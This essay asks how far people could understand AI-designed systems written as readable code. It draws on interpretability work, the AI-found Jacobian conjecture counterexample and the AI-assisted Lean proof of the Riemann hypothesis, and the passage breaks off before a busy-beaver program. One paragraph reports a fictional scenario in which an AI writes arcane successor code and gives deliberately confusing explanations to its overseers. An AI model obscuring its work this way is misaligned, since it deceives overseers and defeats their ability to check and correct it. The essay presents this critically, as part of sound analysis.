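# Superhuman Concepts and the Limits of Readable Code

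## The question and the argument behind it

Almost all of today's strongest AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes down how a neural network works inside. Engineers choose a structure and a training procedure, and training determines the rest. An AI system more capable than its makers might instead design its successors and write them as programs. People could then read the design line by line, which they cannot do with a trained network. But they might not understand it, since a program can rest on ideas that its reader has never met. How far could people understand an AI system written as readable code if no person had the concepts behind it?

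### Weights and code

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. For a network that plays a video game, the input is the state of the board and the output is a move. Training starts from roughly random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the result. Nobody picks the individual weights, and usually nobody can say what a single weight is for. A conventional program, by contrast, is text written by somebody who decided what each line should do and usually named the parts. *Explicit code* means a design written in this way, as program text or formal definitions whose every step a reader can inspect.

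Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, compared networks that play a simplified version of Breakout, an arcade game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. One was trained in the ordinary way. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of another directly, in a single reply and without running any code. The trained network uses nearly all of its roughly twenty thousand weights, most of them at small values, while Astra's uses about 4 percent and leaves the rest at zero. The team then gave two AI models Astra's weights and the rules of the game, and asked them to translate the network into Python. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network follows a simple plan in which two units detect which way the ball is moving, four calculate the column where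 it will land, and the next layer sends the paddle there.

So a list of weights can be readable. Astra's network is readable because its weights encode a plan made beforehand. This approach worked less well for handwritten digits, because nobody has a tidy set of rules for telling a 4 from a 9. Astra's hand-made digit networks got about half of the test images right. A crude comparison with the average picture of each digit got 82 percent right, and a trained network of the same shape got 97 percent. The work took three days and covered only one task without clear rules, so it is limited evidence. Still, it fits the usual reason for accepting opacity, that training finds good solutions to problems for which people have no good program.

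### Concepts and legibility

The Breakout plan consists of concepts: the ball's direction and the column where it will land. A *concept*, or abstraction, is a compact unit of knowledge that leaves out detail and helps with a range of tasks. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition in its study of the chess program AlphaZero, and gives the example of a beak. Someone who knows what a beak is can use it to identify birds without knowing the colour of their feathers. The knowledge can also be passed on to another learner, who then does better at the task.

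Schut and colleagues also divide knowledge into what people and machines share, what only people have, and what only machines have. They write the last region as M − H, the machine's knowledge minus the human's. A *superhuman concept* is a concept in this region that a machine uses to good effect and no person yet has. Their definition requires a concept to be transferable to some other agent, but that agent can be a second AI system, so the definition leaves open whether a person could learn it.

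A design is *legible* when a competent person can say what the parts do and why the whole works, and can predict the effect of a change. Explicit code can be far from legible. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, into a simple programming language. One transformer was trained to find the most frequent character in a string, and its direct translation ran to 16,201,616 lines. The method then removed whatever made no real difference to the answers, leaving three lines that in effect count the characters and favour the one with the highest count. Both versions are explicit, in that a reader could inspect any step, but only the short one is legible. Its concepts are ordinary, so the long version was illegible simply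 because of its length.

### Why code looks promising

If AI systems are going to design AI systems, it seems better that they do so in a form people can at least read. In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon propose that language models write an AI system in plain or nearly plain code and improve it through separate changes, each reviewed before it enters the program. A reviewer could look for the part of the program that sets its aims. Engineers could test each module alone and use the record of changes to find out when and why a bad behaviour was added.

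They also give a rough estimate of how big such a program would be. A person who learned one new concept every minute for twenty years would have about ten million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes a hundred million lines, which is the size they give for Apple's macOS. The estimate counts only human concepts that a person could learn in a minute, and a superhuman designer might use something else. Segerie and Gédéon list it as an open question whether people would find the parts of such a system easy to understand. In their own trial, they assembled a flower recogniser from small networks for petals, leaves and stems. It reached 76 percent accuracy, compared with 92 percent for a single small network trained in the usual way.

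Engineers already value readable code when an AI system produces it. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, found a rule for distributing work across the company's data centres. The rule recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) counted the rule's human-readability as an advantage because engineers could interpret and debug the rule and predict what it would do. This is evidence for the hope, but on a small scale, since the company called the rule simple and a scheduling rule is far less complex than a mind.

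*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025, contains the larger version. In it, an AI system untangles its own circuits and designs a successor partway between a neural network and a traditional program, with many of the weights rewritten as code that is readable but "very long and arcane". The AI likes this approach partly because people will struggle to follow it, and it gives needlessly confusing explanations when they ask. Its concealment is a serious problem, but the question about concepts is separate and would remain even if the AI were honest and wrote as clearly as it could.

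### Olah's curve

The idea that people might get readable code out of a neural network, and that this code might stop helping beyond a certain level of ability, goes back at least to Evan Hubinger's 2019 forum post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The post describes the outlook of Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger warned that the whole post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time.

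A compiler turns the program a person wrote into instructions for a machine. According to Hubinger, Olah imagined the reverse, a process that turns a trained network into code that people can understand. The code might be as big as the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. (The kernel now has over 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026).) But the code would be faithful to the network. In the same discussion, Olah's colleague Gabriel Goh said he took "faithful" to mean that the readable version could replace the original with no effect on its final accuracy.

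Olah also had a curve, which plots how interpretable models are against how capable they are. It has four stretches.

- Very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression, which predicts a quantity by adding up weighted inputs, each coefficient has a plain meaning.
- Somewhat stronger models are a mess. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and so rely on confused ones that only roughly track the real thing.
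- As models get stronger still, the concepts get cleaner and interpretability rises. Olah had found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, and he expected the rise to go on until roughly human-level performance.
- Past that point interpretability falls again, as models move on to what Hubinger describes as "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

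The last stretch of the curve is conjecture, since in 2019 there was no broadly superhuman system to examine and the curve was sketched without measurements. When a commenter asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on it, Olah said he could only offer "wild speculation". He expected that on the downward slope people would meet abstractions that are extremely useful once internalised but "take more and more effort to understand". This leaves open whether such abstractions ever become impossible for people to understand. Hubinger was more hopeful. He suspected that the final fall comes from assuming a human reader, and that interpretability might level off or keep rising for a reader with AI help.

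Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, was not persuaded by the evidence for the rising part either. That evidence came from image classifiers whose concepts looked close to human ones, and Filan pointed out that nobody had a mechanistic account of how the networks built those concepts. He also argued that the curve conflates how easy concepts are to understand with how easy they are to extract from a system, since a system may use simple concepts that are very hard to extract. People easily understand their own concepts, for example, but neuroscientists still cannot recover them in detail from the wiring of a brain.

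Reverse compilation has since worked on small cases. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on eleven algorithmic tasks. The method turned the networks into compact programs on the eight tasks where they had learned to handle inputs longer than any in their training, and failed on the other three. Among the artificial languages tested, it succeeded on nine of the fourteen where the networks had learned to generalize in the same way. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it might contain simple programs for particular jobs. Because these were tiny networks doing textbook tasks, the results are evidence about whether code can be recovered at all, but hardly about what happens past human ability.

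An AI system that wrote its successor as code would avoid the recovery problem, since there would be no weights to search. But the code might still use concepts that humans struggle to understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk, separates these two problems in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, a list of arguments he last revised in 2025. He writes that nobody knows what the language model GPT-3 is thinking, partly because its matrices of numbers are opaque. He also thinks the contents are very likely so alien that they would translate badly into human thought even without that opacity. He asserts this more than he argues for it, but the distinction is useful even if he is wrong about the contents.

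### The argument in four premises

Put together, these worries make an argument against expecting much from readable code.

1. A designer much stronger than people will use some concepts that people lack.
2. Those concepts do essential work in the systems it designs.
3. Explicit code states the steps of a design without supplying the concepts behind them.
4. People cannot acquire those concepts at an acceptable cost.

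Therefore the code stays illegible where it matters, however plain the writing.

The first premise is the right-hand end of Olah's curve. It is easily confused with the weaker claim that a strong designer will surprise people. Engineers can be surprised by a clever arrangement of things they already understand. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told Google DeepMind (2026) that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the company's next generation of AI chips. His remark does not show that anyone lacked a concept.

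Yudkowsky illustrates the third premise well. Someone in the thirteenth century who was shown the correct design of an air conditioner still would not see why the air comes out cold. They might follow every pipe and valve on the drawing, but they would not know the physics that makes the design work, such as the fact that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates, and the drawing does not explain it. The example does not support the fourth premise and, if anything, counts against it. Many people now understand air conditioners with the same kind of brain as the thirteenth-century reader, because they had teachers who could draw on several centuries of other people's work.

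The argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as an "acceptable cost". Ten years of study by a few hundred specialists might be worthwhile for a system that runs unchanged for decades, but it would be useless if a new design replaced the old one every few months. The argument also needs all four premises to be about the same concepts. If the essential concepts turn out to be learnable, and the unlearnable ones only reduce the running time slightly, each premise may be true of some concept and the conclusion still fails.

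The first premise would be false if stronger machines win by speed and memory while using concepts people already have, or if different minds studying the same world settle on roughly the same concepts (the natural abstraction hypothesis). The second would be false if the unfamiliar concepts help only slightly, so that a designer could replace them with familiar ones and lose little. The third would be false if a careful reader could work out the missing concepts from the code itself, and the fourth if people could learn them with good teaching and a tolerable amount of time. Researchers have tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero in this way. Someone could also accept all four premises and have AI assistants read the code, but people would then be relying on the assistants' understanding instead of their own.

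## What explicit code shows a reader and what it leaves out

The argument's third premise holds that explicit code states the steps of a design without supplying the concepts behind them. Whether that is true depends on what a reader wants to know. Here is a complete program in the language Python, with names that give nothing away:

```
def f(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
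```

Anyone who knows Python can say what each step does. The program takes two whole numbers and replaces them with the second number and the remainder from dividing the first by the second. It repeats this until the remainder is zero. Starting with 48 and 18, it gets 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, and returns 6.

A reader could follow all of this and still not know that the program computes the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both inputs exactly. A reader who knows that may still not know why the method works. It works because any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides the remainder, 12, and any number that divides both 18 and 12 also divides 48. Each step therefore keeps the common divisors the same while the numbers shrink.

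Explicit code guarantees only the first of these, knowledge of the steps. A reader could learn what the function computes if it were accurately renamed `greatest_common_divisor`, but could not learn from any name why the steps work. The programmer could explain why in a comment, but only if they know.

### How programmers read

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that expert programmers rely on two kinds of knowledge. The first kind is a stock of "plans", generic fragments of code for common jobs. To add up a list, for example, a programmer sets a total to zero and then adds each item to it in a loop. An expert who sees the zero and the loop recognises the plan and hardly needs to trace the steps. The second kind is a set of conventions for combining plans, which Soloway and Ehrlich call rules of discourse.

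If that is right, experts should lose much of their advantage on a program that runs correctly but breaks the conventions. For example, a variable called `max` might hold the smallest value found so far. The name doesn't change what the program does or make the code less explicit, but it leads an experienced reader to expect the wrong plan. Soloway and Ehrlich tested their proposal in two studies, and the results supported it.

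Stan Letovsky built a similar idea into software in the 1980s. For his doctoral thesis he studied transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. He also wrote a system that searched a program for familiar "motifs" from a library and replaced each one with a reference. He hoped this would make programs shorter and easier to understand. His *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics, after complaints that a batch of proofs from OpenAI gave no insight. Mathematicians now write many proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line, so the step from programs to proofs is small. Letovsky suggests that one measure of a proof's comprehensibility could be its size relative to a shared library of definitions and results, so that material the reader already knows adds nothing to that size.

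Reusing earlier definitions can make code far shorter. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) measured definitions in MathLib, a large library of mathematics in Lean. As written, definitions built on many layers of earlier definitions are about as long as those built on few. But when the team expanded every reference down to primitive symbols, the length grew exponentially with the number of layers. A reader who doesn't already know the library has to work through part of that expansion to understand a definition only a few lines long.

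Wolfram Institute's *Who Can Understand the Proof?* describes a complicated proof that software generated and then turned into a function. Running the function applies all the lemmas (intermediate results) and confirms the conclusion. This shows that the proof works but gives a person no idea why.

Readers seem to understand code largely by matching it to patterns they already know, so the same text can be legible to one person and not to another. But the evidence for this mostly concerns programs written by people who share their readers' habits, and a result from an AI system is a harder test.

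### A counterexample in three lines

A polynomial map takes in several numbers and returns the same number of new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. With three inputs, x, y and z, it sends each point in space to a point in space. Its *Jacobian determinant* at a point measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume nearby. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places. Where it is zero, this can fail, as it does for the one-variable map x². In one variable the determinant is the derivative, here 2x, which is zero at 0. The map folds the number line over at that point, so 1 and −1 land together.

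The Jacobian conjecture is that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and subtracting y² from the first number undoes it. In effect, the conjecture is that a polynomial map that never merges neighbouring points never merges distant ones either. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026), Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable version in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller the general one in 1939. Several well-known mathematicians published proofs that contained subtle errors.

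On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The title of the Monash Lens article is the text of his announcement. The map has three outputs:

- F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the single point (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then F₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, F₂ is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and F₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

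Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to confirm the determinant, the three points and the absence of a polynomial inverse in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July. Within about a day, then, people knew every step of the map and exactly what it achieved, but not why such a map should exist. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, recalls in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the map, beyond his use of AI.

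### Why it looked like a miracle

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) shows why the map is surprising by counting conditions and coefficients. The map has degree 7, meaning that its highest-degree terms multiply seven variables together. Each term of the determinant multiplies three derivatives of degree up to 6, so the determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has (21 choose 3) = 1,330 coefficients. All except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 conditions (Tao's post prints 1,299, apparently a slip). A polynomial of degree 7 has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 to adjust. With far more conditions than adjustable coefficients, nobody would expect a solution.

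This count makes the map look more surprising than it is. Only F₁ has degree 7. The others have degrees 6 and 4, so the determinant has degree at most 14, which leaves 679 conditions on 239 coefficients. The map also has a symmetry, which Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen use to explain its shape in *Jacobian Conjecture*. If you multiply x by some number and divide y by that number and z by its square, each output is only rescaled. The three outputs have just 16 terms in total. For a map with this symmetry whose outputs contain z only to the first power, as these do, the determinant can have at most 18 non-constant terms. That still allows more conditions than coefficients, but a patient person could search for a solution. A reader can find the symmetry in the formula, but it does not explain why the last 18 conditions hold.

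### Tao's digestion

Two days after the announcement, Tao published what he called a "digestion", a restatement meant to show why the result holds. Other mathematicians had already begun to explain the map geometrically, and he wanted a version with little algebraic geometry and as few unexplained coincidences as possible. He split the problem into three requirements. The map must never merge neighbouring points, it must merge some distant ones, and its inputs must form ordinary three-dimensional space, at least after a polynomial change of variables.

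He starts by multiplying a linear form L = as + bt by a quadratic form Q = cs² + dst + et², where s and t are variables and a to e are numbers. The product is a cubic form with coefficients ac, ad + bc, ae + bd and be. This multiplication is already a polynomial map, taking five numbers to four.

The map merges distant points because a typical cubic can be written as L times Q in three ways. It is a product of three linear forms, L₁L₂L₃, and any of them can be L, with the product of the other two as Q. These three choices are different inputs that give the same cubic. Similarly, 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 can be written as a prime times the rest in three ways: 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6.

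A less interesting way to get the same product is to double L and halve Q. Tao removes this freedom with the *resultant*, a²e − abd + b²c, which is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. Doubling L and halving Q doubles the resultant, so requiring it to be 1 leaves just one pair from each family of rescaled copies. The inputs then form a four-dimensional space.

The same condition prevents the map from sending two nearby pairs (L, Q) to the same product. Since the resultant is not zero, the root of L differs from both roots of Q. Changing L and Q very slightly moves the roots of the product only very slightly, so it stays obvious which root came from L. Tao now has two of his three requirements, and neither looks miraculous.

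The third requirement is harder because the four-dimensional space of pairs is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao therefore reduces it to three dimensions by keeping only the pairs whose product satisfies one linear equation. He calls the set of allowed cubics a slice. Each slice has three roots of its own, and up to symmetry, slices differ only in how many of these roots coincide. The construction works only when exactly two do. The simplest such slice consists of the cubics whose s²t coefficient is 1, which means that ad + bc = 1.

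The inputs are now all the values of a, b, c, d and e that satisfy two equations:

- a²e − abd + b²c = 1
- ad + bc = 1

If a is not zero, the second equation determines d and then the first determines e, so b and c can be anything and each value of a gives a plane. If a is zero, the equations reduce to b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e can be anything. This also gives a plane. The space is therefore a stack of planes, one for each value of a, like ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao then finds polynomial coordinates that cover the whole stack without a break at a = 0, including b = 1 + ay. When he writes the multiplication map in these coordinates, he gets Alpöge's map, apart from trivial rescaling and reordering.

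Alpöge's formulas are much easier to read after this. His x is the coefficient a, and the recurring expression 1 + xy is b. The point (x, y, z) stands for a pair whose linear part is xs + (1 + xy)t. For the three points that the map sends to the same output, the linear parts are t, s − t/2 and −(s + t/2). Up to sign, these are the three factors of the cubic s²t − t³/4. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (Mboya, Mboya and Kinyanjui, 2026) describes the whole map in much the same way, as taking a cubic with one of its roots marked and removing the mark.

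That description is shorter than the formulas if the reader knows about cubics and their roots, which fits Letovsky's idea of size relative to a library. But the original map was already short enough for a social media post, and Tao's explanation is many times longer. The explanation shortened the account of why the map works.

### The step Tao could not explain

For one step of the digestion, Tao could verify by calculation that a slice with two equal roots works, but he wrote that he lacked "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why. He was in the position of someone who has traced the divisor program on many inputs and seen it succeed every time, but can't fully explain why it works.

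In August, van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) gave a geometric reason in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*. He remarks that explicit computation here "does not shed light on the underlying geometry" and instead derives the result from a general theorem. For each fixed position of L's root, the possible positions of Q's two roots form a projective plane, which is an ordinary plane with extra points at infinity. The construction usually removes two lines from this plane. One consists of the cases where L and Q share a root, and the other of the cases where no rescaling can bring the product into the slice. The theorem implies that what remains, taken over all positions of L's root, is ordinary three-dimensional space exactly when the two lines coincide at a single position. The lines coincide once if exactly two of the slice's roots are equal, and never if all three are different.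 If all three are equal, the slice condition removes an entire plane at one position. Van Dobben de Bruyn states that he used no AI in this work.

### Old ideas in an unfamiliar arrangement

The missing reason needed no new concept. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, calls the mechanism "strikingly classical" and explains it with a picture due to the mathematician David Speyer. A point outside a parabola lies on two of the curve's tangent lines. For the curve behind Alpöge's map, a cubic with a sharp point, a typical point of the plane lies on three. The map that takes a position on the curve and a distance along the tangent line there, and returns the point reached, must therefore be three-to-one. Neighbouring points merge only along the curve itself, and a suitable change of variables moves the places where they merge to infinity.

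On 19 July the map looked as though it might rest on some alien idea, but a few days later it turned out to rest on cubics and tangent lines. This is a good reason not to infer a superhuman concept from first impressions. The case leaves open how Claude Fable found the map, because its reasoning may have differed from the later explanation of why the map works. When Monash Lens published its article, nobody outside had seen Alpöge's prompts or the model's replies.

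Van den Essen tried to reconstruct a route a person could have taken. His former student Stefan Maubach had noticed that F₃ is a product, x(2 − 3xy − x²z), which no output of a reversible polynomial map can be. Van den Essen therefore began with the simplest similar expression he could think of, x + x²y + x³z, and assumed that the other two outputs contained z only to the first power. He then solved for the coefficients, taking the simplest option wherever he had a choice. This led him to Alpöge's map, up to rescaling. The algebra is elementary, but it explains less than Tao's version. A reader can follow every choice without seeing why the equations have a solution, and van den Essen took his starting point from the finished answer.

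People can now change the map and predict what will happen, which is a better sign that they understand it and part of what makes a design legible. One day after Alpöge's post, the mathematician Gallagher gave a recipe for a three-dimensional counterexample in which a typical output comes from d different inputs, for any d of 3 or more. Gao later extended the tangent construction and built new maps in four and five dimensions, with 5, 10, 6 and 12 inputs for a typical output. Gao credits the AI model Claude Fable 5 with helping on the proofs and the writing, and says that the main idea and framework were his own.

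Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues cite Gao's paper but did not make the connection. They show that a few simple conditions determine which terms appear in the map, and they call the coefficients of those terms an open problem, although Tao's construction had already produced them in July. The coefficients still look arbitrary to someone who doesn't see the multiplication of forms behind them.

The third premise is right about the text, since neither roots nor tangents appear in Alpöge's three lines. But readers can do more than the premise implies, because mathematicians recovered those ideas from the text within days. It helped that the map was tiny, that it came with one precise claim anyone could check, and that many specialists wanted to know the answer. Most importantly, they already had the ideas they needed and only had to recognise them. Readers of code that rests on a superhuman concept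 would have to come up with the concept themselves or learn it from someone or something else.

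## Length, calculation and missing concepts as separate causes of opacity

People can fail to understand code even when they have every concept it uses. The code may simply be too long, like the program of sixteen million lines that Huang and colleagues cut to three. Or it may be short but take so many steps to run that nobody can follow them. There is good reason to suspect a missing concept only when neither length nor calculation explains the difficulty.

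Each cause has its own remedy, so trying the remedies can show which cause is present. If the obstacle is length, a shorter version with the same content will help. If it is calculation, a faster reader would do better, and one who could do millions of steps in their head would not be stuck. If it is a missing concept, brevity and speed help little, and the reader needs a new idea. Real cases, such as a proof from November 2026, tend to mix the three.

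### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. For a million, the formula gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is a precise statement about the zeros of the zeta function. In effect, it means that the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000.

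On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about a family of related functions. He published a four-page announcement but no paper. The proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one file contained comments.

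The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared a day later and expressed full confidence in the proof, for four reasons. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

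That settled whether the theorem is true. But when the mathematician Alex Kontorovich considered whether he understood the proof, he answered "Not yet" (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

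Length alone could explain much of this. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that reading all 17 million lines at an ordinary pace for English prose would take more than thirteen working years. Alpöge also had an unreleased prose draft, which *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts at 60,000 pages. He admitted that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 pages was a joke, and said that most of the draft was probably unnecessary.

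A formal proof can be long without containing anything strange. Number theorists have understood Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude's Lean version is 13 million lines long. Wiles could cite earlier work that a Lean proof has to spell out. The Riemann proof is similar. Jay reports that the final argument needs only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds tools for it, many of them established theories that Lean's library had never included.

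Volunteers tried to shrink the proof by deleting everything the final theorem doesn't use. This removed only about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this edition proves the same five theorems and passed all his checks. At Cutts's pace, a person could read it in about sixteen working days.

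Sernau's team also made an edition for people to read, with a clearer structure and far more documentation. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition, so the shortest version of a proof is not always the easiest to follow.

### Old tools or new ideas

With most of the length gone, the remaining source of opacity is how new the ideas are. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas of the original proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that lead from the estimate to the theorem. The estimate gives an upper bound on certain sums over primes. If the hypothesis were false, some of these sums would have to exceed that bound.

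The proof of the estimate combines several established tools, including the theta lift, which converts one highly symmetric function into another. Mathematicians have used theta lifts for decades, but this proof chains together about √x of them for a sum of length x, or about a thousand when x is a million. Claude suggested making the chain this long, and Alpöge expected its length to astonish other mathematicians.

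The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis looks more like existing mathematics used on a very large scale than a superhuman concept. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Any one reader may lack many of the concepts involved, but a concept is not superhuman if another human specialist understands it.

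Alpöge thinks concepts are missing. McBurnett reports his view that any real difficulty is a sign that mathematicians have set the subject up badly. Even if he is right, Claude may not have had the missing concepts either. A proof can be long and awkward because whoever wrote it, person or machine, lacked the idea that would have shortened it. An idea the machine lacked is not a superhuman concept in this sense, because the machine has to use the concept for it to count as one.

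By the end of November, people had begun to work through the proof with a lot of help from AI. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function alone. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies exactly which steps it assumes without proof. The company Axiom has extended the method to the corresponding hypothesis for whole families of number systems, so far assuming that three published theorems hold.

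These results came quickly, but the proof was far from understood at the start. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. For now, the evidence favours length as the main obstacle, since most of the text was dispensable and most of the known ingredients are old. If specialists spend a year or two with the readable edition and still cannot explain why the estimate holds, a missing concept will look much more likely.

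### Whether a proof has to be understood

Some people would not call the 17 million lines a proof. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible, and that mathematicians must be able to share its ideas. Most knowledge rests on somebody else's word, they argue, but a person who follows a proof can, in principle, see that the theorem is true without trusting anyone. Someone who accepts a theorem because a computer has checked it is relying on testimony again.

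Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know.

Cutts disagrees about the Riemann proof and thinks that anyone who trusts Lean as a checker has to accept it. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, is a relatively simple program that people can read. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. Relying on them still requires trust, but in something small that a sceptic can inspect.

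Readable proofs have their own problems. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. Yet within about eight hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models had found problems in it and written to Vakil about them. McBurnett reports that a project of about ninety people then translated the argument into Lean and found that it rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

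The reply works if the purpose of a proof is to establish truth. That is roughly what Hales (2026) cares about most in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, since he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability. The reply doesn't help someone who wants to know why the theorem holds. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit traditionally given to new proofs. That seems right, because checking and explaining have become separate jobs. Cohn's worry is more serious for an AI system written as code, because a checker can confirm that the code has a stated property, but somebody has to know which properties to check.

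Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that a neural network can beat a grandmaster at chess, although nobody can explain what insight it uses. Chess also has an older kind of perfect player that contains no neural network, and its workings are fully open to inspection.

### Perfect chess without reasons

An endgame table lists every possible arrangement of a few chess pieces and gives the result of perfect play from each. Programmers build it backwards from the checkmates, which are losses for the player to move. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. They apply these two rules until no new wins or losses appear, and the remaining positions are draws. The table also records how long each win takes against the best defence.

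A team at Moscow State University completed the tables for seven pieces in 2012, and they contain a win that takes 549 moves. In 1991 Lewis Stiller computed a six-piece ending in which the stronger side needs 243 moves just to reach a simpler winning position. The chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

The seven-piece tables cover more than 400 trillion positions, far too many to read, but a short program containing the rules of chess and the backward method generates all of them. A reader can understand that program completely and still not see why the king should step left on move 112, so length isn't the real problem. The move is right because every other move takes longer to win or gives up the win. Checking this means going through an enormous number of variations, which a much faster reader could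 do.

A new idea can also help. Players long believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops from a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 Ken Thompson's table showed that the bishops win, though it can take 66 moves. The grandmaster John Nunn later studied such tables and turned some of their results into advice for players in his books. So part of what looked like pure calculation was something people could learn. The same may be true of the 549-move win, or there may be nothing to learn from it except the moves.

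### Ten instructions and 47 million steps

A Turing machine is a very simple computer. It has an endless strip of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step the head writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right and switches to a new state, as a fixed table directs. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with a given number of states can run on a strip of zeros and still come to a halt. The record holders are called busy beavers. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the one for five states in 1989, and this is its complete program:

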